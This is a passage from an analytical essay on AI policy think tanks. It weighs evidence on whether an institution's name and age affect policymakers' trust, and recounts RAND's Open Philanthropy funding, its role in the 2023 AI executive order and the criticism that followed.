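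The largest drawback of a hosted centre is that the funder has less control. CSET is legally part of Georgetown, not Open Philanthropy, and a funder that disliked a new director could stop paying but could not take the staff, data and name elsewhere. Ed Scott kept the Center for Global Development independent partly to avoid such limits. A hosted centre is also poorly suited to campaigning if its host or its own rules discourage lobbying, so a funder that wants advocacy for a particular bill would do better with a separate organization.

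## Whom policymakers believe

Paying for RAND's or Georgetown's name makes sense only if policymakers treat a report differently because it carries that name. People usually call this effect credibility, which can mean that a congressional aide opens a report because she knows the sender, that she believes its findings, or that she can safely cite it in a memo or speech that opponents will search for weak points.

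A source can be read, believed or cited without being all three. An aide might read a memo from a three-year-old group, believe it, and still cite RAND for the same point because she won't have to explain what RAND is. Most research on the subject deals with belief and citation, and very little of it concerns AI.

### The same text under a different name

In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, asked policy analysts in the province's government to read research summaries on the minimum wage and income splitting, a tax policy. The summaries came from academics, think tanks and advocacy groups. Half of the analysts saw each summary's real source, and the other half saw a source assigned at random. All of them rated each summary on a four-point scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible". Both groups read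 the same text, so a large difference in their ratings had to come from the named source.

In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein gives two examples of how strongly a text's named source affected analysts' ratings. Under its own name, a text from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning Canadian think tank, had the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage articles. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300 per cent. When a text by Toronto economists was attributed to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, its odds of a higher rating fell by 68 per cent.

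Changes in odds sound bigger than changes in shares, but these effects are still big for a change of name. If 30 per cent of analysts had called the Fraser text at least somewhat credible, a fourfold increase in the odds would raise that share to about 63 per cent. If 80 per cent had said the same of the Toronto text, a 68 per cent fall in the odds would reduce the share to about 56 per cent.

Analysts rated universities the most credible overall, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups. Doberstein calls this a "credibility bonus" for academics and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups. He repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, and *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports that the original findings held. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016) puts the total at 701 analysts across the four provinces. A replication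 by an independent team would be more convincing, but the finding doesn't depend on one office or one small sample.

The experiments provide little evidence that officials believe a think tank because it is old. The Fraser Institute and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives were both decades old, and their names lowered the ratings. Politics is a more likely explanation, because analysts gave much lower ratings to sources they saw as ideological. Doberstein makes an exception for the handful of think tanks with no obvious leaning, and RAND wants officials to see it as one of these. Funders need a comparison between an old think tank and a new one with the same politics, but none is reported.

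The results look better for a hosted centre such as CSET, which can put Georgetown's name on its reports. Nobody knows whether an official who sees both names thinks of a university or a think tank. Congressional aides may react differently from Canadian civil servants, because aides work for politicians and often want material that helps their side. Most policy analysts already know roughly what position the Fraser Institute takes on the minimum wage, but few would know what to expect from a paper on verifying the location of AI chips. They might rely more on the institution's name because they can't judge the content, or ignore the name because they learn nothing about the subject from it.

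Doberstein gave his analysts the texts, so his experiments don't test how a busy official decides what to open. Hawkins's *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* describes a randomized trial of that decision with more than 2,000 government officials in Peru. The researchers varied the messages inviting officials to learn from a website they had built, which summarized more than 400 studies. Officials strongly preferred messages from American students to those from Peruvian students. The sender's gender made no difference, and neither did telling officials that other people were interested.

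All the senders were students, so expertise probably doesn't explain the gap. The trial suggests that an official's impression of the sender matters before she reads any of the research. A familiar name seems most likely to help a think tank at this point, although an American student's message in Peru differs greatly from a RAND report in Washington.

### Citations and invitations in Congress

Joshua Lerner's *Getting the message across* (2018) examines how members of Congress use think tanks. His doctoral thesis, *Using Ideas As My Maps* (2017), gives a fuller account, covering about 125 American think tanks with data ending in 2005. Lerner counted how often each one appeared in the Congressional Record and how often committees called its staff to testify. He estimated each think tank's politics from its board members' campaign donations, on a scale where zero was neutral and the most extreme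 think tank in the sample scored 1.35.

More extreme think tanks were cited more often but called to testify less. A move of 0.2 away from neutral was associated with about 20 more citations and about 10 fewer calls to testify. Lerner's explanation is that members who cite a think tank in a speech usually want support for a position they already hold, whereas a witness has to look like an expert. His count also includes some citations by members who were attacking the think tank. Still, it seems that a member can safely cite a source in a floor speech when only their own party likes it.

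Testimony was less strongly associated with a think tank's age than with its staff's background. Each additional year of age was associated with about 1 per cent more testimony, compared with about 5 per cent for each additional employee who had worked in the federal government or Congress, or as a registered lobbyist. One such employee was thus equivalent to about five years of age, although the published figures are rounded and the true ratio could be from three to eleven. Ten more of these employees were associated with 70 to 200 more calls to testify, depending on how many the think tank already had.

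Lerner's figures don't prove that hiring former officials causes invitations. Former officials may prefer to work at think tanks that Congress already consults. His sample also came from an earlier study of think tanks that members had cited, so it left out new groups that Congress ignored.

More recent counts show that a fairly young organization can become prominent. According to Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Foreign influence?*, think tanks supplied 6 per cent of witnesses before House committees from 2011 to 2018, and nearly a quarter of those before the Foreign Affairs Committee. The American Enterprise Institute testified 122 times, the Heritage Foundation 115 and CSIS 94. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which was only about ten years old in 2011, came fourth with 72 appearances. Brookings, founded in 1916, was not in the top four. However, Republicans controlled the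 House throughout those years, and three of the top four think tanks are conservative or hawkish.

The majority party also affects which research committees cite. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced citations among about two million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Democratic-controlled committees cited left-leaning think tanks more, and Republican-controlled committees cited right-leaning ones more. Left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks turned more often to non-ideological institutions such as RAND when they relied on published science. This is probably the best evidence that both parties can safely cite an institution seen as neutral. But RAND is both old and neutral, so its example can't show which of the two matters.

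Kim and colleagues also examined how often 202 think tanks were cited by other think tanks. After allowing for revenue, output, politics, location and the use of science, being fifty years older was associated with about 22 per cent more citations. The margin of error ran from slightly fewer citations to about 60 per cent more, so the true effect could be zero. Each additional thousand documents was associated with about 19 per cent more citations, a much more certain result.

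The researchers also used a measure that gives more weight to citations from prominent think tanks. Age had a small positive association with that measure, but the association disappeared when they left out eight data points with an unusually strong influence on the result. A few famous institutions may therefore account for most of the association.

These figures compare think tanks with similar revenue and output, but an old institution often has more of both, which benefits its funders. That is a fair objection to using the figures as a case against old institutions. However, a funder can also get those advantages by giving a new group money to hire people and publish more.

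### Trust and party

Even the most respected academic names carry more weight with Democrats than with Republicans. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) analysed 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

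Only 5 to 6 per cent of the scientific papers were cited by both sides, less than half the share the researchers would expect if party made no difference. In one pair of documents on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited 62 papers between them, with only one in common. The study left out think tanks without a clear political leaning, so it doesn't show how Congress treats an institution like RAND.

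An earlier version of the research by Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2024) included a survey of about 3,500 political elites and public servants. Among Democrats, 96 per cent at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 per cent of Republicans. About 61 per cent of Democrats but only 23 per cent of Republicans called the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, "very trustworthy" on public policy. The National Academy of Sciences was founded in 1863, but its long experience has not made it equally credible to everyone. A university's name might also help CSET less in a Republican office than Doberstein's results would suggest.

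Respondents to that survey worked in many parts of government and politics. Andrew Rich's 1997 survey covered a more relevant group because it included congressional aides. Its respondents placed the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, then about 16 years old and younger than many of its competitors, in the top ten. Neither survey asked about AI think tanks.

A neutral reputation could also become less useful if AI divides the parties more sharply. According to LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, committees tend to call more witnesses from party-aligned think tanks on issues where the parties disagree more. Lerner found that neutral think tanks testified more, but his data end in 2005 and compare think tanks across all subjects. RAND's neutral reputation did not prevent political attacks over its links to Open Philanthropy. A funder that wants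 influence with both parties may need a neutral institution for some work and, for other work, separate groups trusted by each party.

### Who speaks at AI hearings

There is much less evidence about AI witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Many of the 21 witnesses came from technology companies, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Helen Toner of CSET testified, but nobody from RAND, CNAS or CSIS did.

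Toner's invitation is weak evidence for the value of CSET's name, because the committee may have cared much more about her time at OpenAI. The hearing was on "insiders' perspectives", and she had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Leach classified her as an academic formerly in the technology industry, so at least one outside observer counted CSET as part of a university, which is what a hosted centre would hope for.

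House committees have heard from think tanks of very different ages. CSET's executive director spoke at a House Science Committee hearing when the centre was about four years old (transcript in Tech Policy Press, *House Hearing on AI Advancing Innovation in the National Interest*). In 2025, witnesses from the R Street Institute, founded in 2012, and the AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, took opposite sides on a proposed pause in state AI regulation (Tech Policy Press, *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*).

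Older institutions still advertise their age. Turner Lee (2025), a Brookings scholar testifying on AI, told a House subcommittee that Brookings had "a history of over 100 years", then described her own research on technology policy. The subcommittee's invitation to her doesn't show whether its members cared about the institution or the expert.

Committees also invite back people they know. An analyst at the R Street Institute testified at three House AI hearings in three months, on competition with China, state regulation and the government's own use of AI. A count by institution would credit R Street with three appearances, all by the same person. One speaker at a House panel in April 2026 came from the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Carrier Management (2026) identified him as a former Pentagon official. A new group can thus gain credibility from a staff member's former employer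 without any grant to that employer.

### Expertise, speed and personal reputation

Supporters of new organizations argue that an organization's age matters less in a fast-changing technical field. An institution may have advised the Pentagon for decades without employing anyone who understands how to train an AI model. Congressional offices also have few staff and little time, so a quick, correct answer from a little-known expert may be more useful than a famous institution's report six months later.

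The research gives this argument some support. Kim and colleagues estimate that a think tank whose documents all cited science would receive about twice as many citations from other think tanks as one whose documents never did. The pattern held for left-leaning, right-leaning and non-ideological think tanks. Citing science and being cited by other think tanks are rough signs of expertise and influence, respectively, but both bear more directly on the argument than an institution's founding date does.

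Evidence about responsiveness comes mainly from people who know think tanks well. E.J. Fagan, a political scientist who studies partisan think tanks, said in the Niskanen Center's *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* that most think tanks believe they can best gain influence by acting as "surrogate staff for policymakers." Some important ones get only about a thousand views on their videos, because they are trying to reach a small number of people in government. Robert Greenstein did this kind of staff work before his think tank existed, when he wrote a two-page memo for Senator Dole.

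New groups have sometimes gained officials' attention within two or three years, as CSET and the Institute for Progress did. But like Greenstein, their founders already had experience in government or at older policy institutions. A new organization can therefore overcome its lack of history if its leaders have enough of this experience, though these cases don't show how an equally expert group would fare if its leaders were unknown in Washington.

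Established institutions also benefit from the reputations of their people. It's hard to say how much CNAS's name added to Richard Danzig's own reputation among defence officials. Lerner's results fit the view that an organization's people matter more than its age. A new group can hire experienced people if it can afford them and persuade them to join.

This research gives funders more reason to pay for experienced people and a reputation for neutrality than for an institution's age alone. An established institution may be the easiest place to find both. If a new organization can recruit people with similar records, an older name probably adds less than its supporters suppose, at least for testimony. The name could still help get an unsolicited report read, though the evidence is weakest there.

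### How to compare old and new AI groups

An experiment like Doberstein's could test whether an organization's name affects how policymakers judge its work. Researchers could give congressional aides short memos on AI policy and randomly attribute each memo to RAND, CSET, IAPS or an invented group. They could also vary the author's biography, so that half of the memos under each name were attributed to a former Pentagon official. Aides would say whether they would open the memo, whether they believed its main claim and whether they would cite it to their boss. The researchers would have to explain the false labels to the aides afterwards.

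The gap between RAND and the invented group would measure the value of a famous name, while the gap between IAPS and the invented group would show how much recognition a new organization had earned. The researchers would need about 390 ratings for each name, or 1,560 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference between, say, 50 and 60 per cent of aides willing to cite a memo. Detecting a 20-point difference would take fewer than 100 ratings per name. Having each aide rate several memos would reduce the number of people needed, but aides are busy and many offices don't allow staff to answer surveys.

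Researchers could use hearing records to check whether aides behave as they say they would. The U.S. House of Representatives publishes witnesses' affiliations, and its record of one AI hearing also marks which witness the minority party invited. Researchers could count every AI witness since CSET opened in 2019, then compare institutions with similar budgets and numbers of former officials. They would have to start from a list of all the groups that received money for AI policy, including those that closed or never testified, because otherwise the new groups in the comparison would mostly be the successful ones.

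Analysts who change employers could be especially useful to study. Tim Fist, for example, took his expertise and contacts with him when he moved from CNAS to the Institute for Progress. If officials consulted such analysts just as often after they moved, the old employer's name probably mattered little. Few analysts make these moves, however. Demand for AI experts has also grown over the same years, so the researchers would need to compare those who moved with colleagues who stayed.

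## What happened at RAND

Jason Matheny became RAND's sixth president (RAND, 2022) on 5 July 2022, weeks after leaving the White House. That August, RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) reported that he wanted to make democracies more competitive, prevent technological disaster and counter the declining role of facts in American politics, which RAND calls Truth Decay. Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND came eight months later, so the money can't explain why Matheny cared about dangerous technology, though it helps explain how much RAND did about it.

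### How Matheny used the gifts

Open Philanthropy said it made the first gift because it had been impressed by Matheny's work at the intelligence agencies' research arm, at CSET and in the White House, and because it thought RAND could use the money to great effect. Matheny put the $5.5 million into a technology policy training programme and a fund for research on new technology and security. In October 2023, according to Good Ventures, he divided another $10.5 million among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. A smaller gift in 2024 went to the training programme and the research fund again. Later that year, according to Open Philanthropy, he gave all of a $6 million gift to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

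Government contracts rarely pay for this kind of work. Matheny told ChinaTalk that fellows in the new Technology and Security Policy Fellowship could decide how to spend about 80 per cent of their time. They spent the rest on analysis for officials, sometimes as senior as an assistant secretary of defence. The China centre and the graduate school show how much freedom Matheny had. Neither is obviously about AI catastrophe, although a funder worried about a race between the United States and China has some reason to want good research on China.

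Canary, RAND's project to test AI models for dangerous abilities, first got its money from a different source. RAND runs it with METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary from donors organized by the Audacious Project. About $17 million was for METR, which presumably left about $21 million for RAND. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* dates Open Philanthropy's own $10 million gift for Canary to September 2025. That gift could be a late payment towards the $38 million or an addition to it.

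The AI gifts with confirmed amounts total $27 million, or $42 million with the Canary money and the uncertain July 2024 payment. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports another gift, of $10 million for biosecurity in May 2023, also for Matheny to allocate. That gift accounts for nearly all of the $10.7 million gap between RAND's 2023 tax data and the published AI gifts.

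### The AI centre and its research

RAND later merged the Technology and Security Policy Center with the Meselson Center, which worked on biosecurity and AI security, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). According to RAND's job advertisement *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, the centres grew to about 75 full-time staff in less than three years. CSET had more than 50 after about two and a half years, so RAND's age doesn't seem to have slowed the centres' growth. RAND says that donors support much of CAST's research and that CAST's researchers often choose their own projects.

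CAST's best-known publication is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's permission. The report describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Sella Nevo, who led the work and now directs CAST, came to RAND from Google. According to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with Nevo, many leading AI laboratories now use the standard. The interview doesn't list them, but Google DeepMind's published safety framework refers to RAND's levels.

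CAST has since advised the US government and AI laboratories on building data centres that could resist attacks by the most powerful states. Nevo says such states can spend billions of dollars and combine digital attacks, physical attacks and spies among the staff. The centre has also published work on verifying international agreements and on supplying AI with energy. The energy work suits an administration that wants AI to grow quickly.

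Canary's results are more worrying than those of RAND's earlier study of AI and biological attacks. By July 2026, Nevo was reporting that models could use remotely operated laboratories to design and make a range of potentially concerning products with no person involved, and were getting closer to synthesizing pathogens on their own. Canary also found that testing models as agents revealed abilities that earlier tests had missed. Nevo says this work has informed industry and governments about testing models whose weights anyone can download, but he doesn't mention a decision that it changed.

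RAND has long specialised in policy games and has also used them to study AI. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma 2026) drew on 26 games in which advanced AI caused severe economic disruption. Participants worked out which capabilities and plans a government would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control were all at risk. Their answers are beliefs that nobody can yet check against events.

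The public record doesn't show which gifts paid for which of these publications. But Open Philanthropy clearly funded one of CAST's two predecessors, and RAND would have struggled to use government contracts to pay for a team of this size that chose its own questions. The gifts probably greatly increased the amount of AI research at RAND.

### The executive order

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, shows that the order also covered privacy, discrimination by algorithms, lost jobs and the government's own use of AI.

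The dispute over RAND concerns Section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. It required any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above any model publicly known at the time, to report to the government on the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write guidelines for testing AI.

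People at RAND had asked for more than this. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to contacts at the Omidyar Network, a group of philanthropic organizations. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't final.

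Matheny publicly recommended licensing. He was a witness before the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023, according to the U.S. House of Representatives, and also made the case in the Washington Post. In September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks, particularly from biology. Republican Senator Mitt Romney said this and other testimony had deepened his fear of AI. The order Biden signed in October required companies to report, but not to get a licence.

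In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a large part in the order. Its evidence included a recording of an internal RAND meeting, held a few days before the signing, at which Matheny said RAND had helped the White House draft it. A letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), summarizes the competing accounts. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that a senior information scientist, presumably Alstott, and other RAND staff had written "substantial" drafts, especially for Section 4.

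These accounts differ less than they seem to, because a recommendation can be a paragraph ready to paste into an order, which RAND could describe as advice and a reporter could call a draft. The disagreement is about how much RAND wrote and how much of it remained in the final order. Officials and lawyers rewrite an order many times before a president signs it, so only comparing RAND's drafts with the final text could settle the question.

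Cruz compared the order with Alstott's September testimony and found that it contained all six of his recommendations. This is good evidence that the order matched RAND's views, but weak evidence about who wrote which parts. Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when the order must have been well advanced, and he may have recommended measures he already knew the White House was considering. Leading AI companies had also promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release. RAND probably helped shape Section 4, since Matheny said it had helped with the drafting, but the measures might have appeared in some form without RAND.

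Open Philanthropy's influence on the order is even harder to establish. Alstott had already shown his plan to dozens of aides by 19 April 2023, the month of the first AI gift, so he had probably started work on it before RAND received any of the money. Hiday said the gifts did not affect RAND's recommendations. If the funder influenced the order, it most likely did so by giving people who had already formed their views more time and staff.

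President Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), less than 15 months after it was issued. An April 2024 paper by RAND researchers, which Cruz's letter quotes, had warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent.

Government testing of AI survived the change of party better than the reporting rules did. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST to carry out its duties under the order, and the Trump administration renamed the institute but kept it. By 2026, the later order involving the National Security Agency had also provided for secret cyber tests. This doesn't show that RAND's advice was right or that anyone was still following it.

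### Critics in the press and on the staff

RAND was under attack over its links to Open Philanthropy before Biden signed his executive order on AI. In October 2023, Politico described a network of researchers and congressional fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government offices and think tanks, including RAND. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said the network's focus on distant catastrophes would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also said licensing would protect the largest AI companies. One of those companies was Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in it, and Matheny had just joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

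Answering each point for RAND, Hiday said strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts of interest, and Hiday called him a "financially disinterested trustee". He added that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. He denied that it or its grantees were trying to make money, and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups.

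Levine's last argument fits the executive order fairly well, because its threshold was far above what a small company could afford to train. It is less convincing about licensing, because a licence could help the companies that already have one if a later competitor has to wait for approval. Hiday's claim about the guidelines could also be true without answering Raji's worry about which subjects the money brought to Congress's attention.

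Some of RAND's own staff were uneasy too. According to Politico's December article, employees raised RAND's links with effective altruism at the internal meeting in October, and some feared for its reputation for objectivity. Nobody outside RAND knows how many colleagues agreed with them. Because RAND researchers mostly choose which projects to join, a bad reputation among staff could have made it hard for CAST to recruit internally. CAST's later growth suggests that this didn't happen, though it could have grown by hiring outsiders while some existing staff kept away.

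### Two letters from Congress

In mid-December 2023, Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST to criticize it for not being transparent about the research grants planned for its new AI Safety Institute and for not announcing a competition. VentureBeat reported that the complaint was mainly about a possible grant to RAND.

The letter was more damaging than a hostile article, because members of both parties signed it and the committee had invited Matheny to testify only six months earlier. But the signers objected to NIST's procedures and didn't want to stop the work. In February 2024 two of them, Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked for an extra $10 million to set up the institute (Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat,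 joined the request.

VentureBeat also reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the institute. They feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. RAND was not involved in that dispute, so some of the suspicion it faced was directed at the effective altruism movement as a whole.

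Cruz's letter of 13 September 2024 was partisan from its first sentence. He was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, and he saw the executive order as a plan to control speech through AI. He accused RAND of having "an outsized role" in drafting it, which he found unsurprising because of RAND's ties to AI companies and its earlier work on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security, which he called censorship.

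The ties Cruz listed were Matheny's seats on Anthropic's trust and Horizon's board, $16 million from Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, a part-time RAND scientist who had sat on OpenAI's board. On misinformation, he cited two research contracts from 2021 and 2022 and a RAND report about tracking false information in virtual worlds.

Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the order. He asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had advised the government on it, and of any staff whom another organization had paid for their RAND work. He also wanted every federal grant or contract since January 2021 that concerned AI or misinformation. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) adds that he asked for a list of meetings. Answering such a letter takes lawyers a lot of time, even when the sender is in the minority and can't issue a subpoena.

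Parts of the letter were wrong or out of date. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Anthropic has said that Matheny left its trust in December 2023, nine months before Cruz wrote, to avoid possible conflicts over policy. The claims about the $16 million and the misinformation contracts were accurate, whatever one thinks of Cruz's interpretation.

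### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The criticism continued after Trump's return. In 2025, hostile coverage quoted a talk in which Matheny had said that contractors and think tank experts can influence the government from outside. Nearly everyone who runs a think tank believes this, but it sounded worse coming from Matheny because RAND had recently helped with an order that Trump had revoked.

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported on records the Examiner had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While Matheny was in the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university monthly. Buchanan became an important architect of the limits on selling advanced chips to China,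 which Anthropic also favoured.

Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He said both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The *Examiner* asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none. The *Examiner* acknowledged that links to CSET didn't mean the centre or its donors had dictated anyone's views.

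The documents described events from before Matheny joined RAND, and none concerned a gift to RAND. RAND still had to deal with the story because it was mainly about RAND's president.

### RAND at the end of 2026

Matheny kept his job through all of this. RAND's *Leadership* page listed him as president in mid-2026, four years after he arrived. In April, RAND (2026) announced three new trustees, two of whom had served in Republican administrations. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty ran the agency responsible for nuclear weapons in Trump's first term. Victoria Coleman led the Pentagon's advanced research agency at the end of that term and was later the Air Force's chief scientist under Biden.

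The government has kept paying too. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show $426 million in revenue from contracts and grants in the year to September 2025, almost unchanged from the year before. Federal agencies supplied 92 per cent of the American part of that revenue, up from 89 per cent. RAND expected no significant contract terminations. Revenue from contracts alone fell by about 5 per cent, to $335 million, which could be an early sign of trouble or an ordinary fluctuation. The accounts also include almost four months of Biden's presidency.

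Donations rose from $33 million to $97 million over the same period. The accounts don't show which donors were responsible for the increase. The attacks evidently did not deter private donors as a group, whatever their effect on RAND's reputation.

RAND also still runs four research centres for federal sponsors, according to its *About NSRD*. One works for the Office of the Secretary of War and the intelligence agencies, among others, and two work for the Army and the Air Force. The fourth works for the Department of Homeland Security, and Cruz had attacked research by that centre's parent division.

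RAND is therefore still useful to a Republican administration, as it was to a Democratic one. Its standing with Republicans in Congress is harder to judge. A defence agency can value RAND's studies of missiles or logistics while its political leaders ignore Matheny's views on AI. Nevo's account of advice to the government on secure data centres is the best sign that officials still want RAND's AI work.

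### What a new group could have done

A new group could have hired most of the important people. Nevo came from Google, and Matheny and Alstott came from the White House. METR, itself a young organization, provides much of the technical expertise for Canary. The White House could also have asked a new group for draft language. RAND's contribution to the order may have owed as much to its staff's recent White House jobs as to its 75-year history.

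A new organization could not have matched RAND's federal research centres. The government signs long-term agreements with the organizations that run such centres and gives them sensitive information that ordinary contractors don't get. According to Matheny, RAND probably conducts more classified war games than any other think tank. This access must help researchers who advise the government on defending AI systems against foreign intelligence services, though much of the benefit would be secret. Most new groups would never build anything similar, and those that did would need years.

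RAND could also withstand a scandal because it had lawyers, a communications office and several hundred million dollars of other work. A think tank with ten analysts and one donor might not have survived two years of press attacks and a senator's demand for its records.

### Who and what caused the trouble

Cruz could have written most of his letter without Open Philanthropy's gifts. RAND would still have had its misinformation contracts and a president who had joined Anthropic's trust. Cruz thought the order threatened free speech, so he would have objected to whoever wrote Section 4, including RAND if it had also helped with the order. The *Examiner* could have run its story even if Open Philanthropy had given RAND nothing.

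But the gifts made the story much easier to tell, because RAND had taken millions from an investor in Anthropic and then helped to write the rules for Anthropic's industry. Without the gifts, the story would have been that a government contractor had advised the government. The worries among RAND's staff were also about the funder and its movement. The complaint about NIST's grants is a mixed case, because NIST was responsible for the lack of a competition, but members might have paid less attention if the likely recipient had not been in the news for its donors.

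Open Philanthropy chose RAND largely because of Matheny, so its money is also hard to separate from his record. It let Matheny decide how to spend the gifts, which tied the money to the person at RAND with the most links to effective altruism and Anthropic. If Open Philanthropy had given the same sums to a named centre, with a committee of outside researchers to allocate them, critics would have had less to criticize. Matheny could also have declined the seat on Anthropic's trust without harming RAND's research.

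Founding a new organization would not have avoided the association with effective altruism. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had recently appeared and that most had links to effective altruism. These groups drew the same suspicion as RAND that autumn and had much less of a reputation to counter it. RAND had more to lose, however. If an administration ever punished it for its AI work, the harm would fall mainly on researchers who study other subjects, few of whom had any say in accepting the gifts.

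## Independence from the funder and agreement with it

If Coefficient Giving withdrew its funding, RAND would have to cut some of its AI research, and IAPS might have to close. Analysts at both can be honest, but those at IAPS have more reason to worry about what the funder thinks. This lack of independence benefits the funder, because a group that relies on its money will probably stay in agreement with it and keep working on the risks it cares about.

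### How much of each budget the funder supplies

The AI gifts to RAND that Open Philanthropy published for 2023 came to $16 million, about 5 per cent of RAND's revenue of more than $350 million. Counting everything Good Ventures paid RAND that year raises the share to about 8 per cent. The 2024 payments were $12.7 million, according to tax filings on Grantable, or about 3 per cent of the $459 million RAND took in from contracts, grants and donations in the year to September 2024.

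The funder looks much bigger when compared with RAND's other donors. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*, an article from about 2020, put RAND's philanthropic contributions at $9.9 million. Good Ventures gave more than two and a half times that in 2023, and its 2024 payments equalled about 39 per cent of the donations in RAND's accounts.

Even these figures leave out donors with similar concerns. RAND's *How We're Funded* names its larger supporters in the year to September 2025. One is the National Philanthropic Trust, "as recommended by Coefficient Giving", so searching the list for Good Ventures would miss the gift. The list also includes Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports AI safety work, but gives no amounts.

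Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* lists Good Ventures as the largest grantmaker to CNAS in tax data from 2019 to 2024, with $3.5 million of the $12.2 million in recorded grants, ahead of the Smith Richardson Foundation's $2.1 million. These data leave out most gifts from companies, governments and individuals, so Good Ventures' share of CNAS's total income was probably well below 28 per cent.

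Rethink Priorities files the tax return that covers IAPS, so public filings don't show IAPS's income separately. The 2025 grant provides about $5.8 million a year. If other donors gave IAPS $1 million a year, the funder's share would be about 85 per cent, and it would stay above half unless other donors gave at least $5.8 million. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* describes an earlier grant as support for staff salaries and other operating costs. Losing such a grant would threaten the whole organization, rather than the single piece of work that a project grant supports.

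Open Philanthropy's matching offer encourages CLTR to find other donors, but it also increases Open Philanthropy's own contribution. If CLTR raised the full £3 million that Open Philanthropy agreed to match, Open Philanthropy would supply £7 million of the £10 million total, or 70 per cent. If the same donors had given £3 million without a match, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 57 per cent. The full match reduces CLTR's dependence on Open Philanthropy only if those donors would otherwise have given less than about £1.7 million.

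| Recipient | Period | Funder's money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| RAND | 2023 | $16 million (AI gifts) | Revenue of over $350 million | About 5% |
| RAND | 2024 | $12.7 million | Contracts, grants and donations of $459 million | About 3% |
| RAND | 2024 | $12.7 million | Donations of $33 million | About 39% |
| CNAS | 2019–2024 | $3.5 million | Recorded grants of $12.2 million | 28% |
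| CSET | Since 2019 | $102 million | All donors, $110 million to $168 million | 61–93% |
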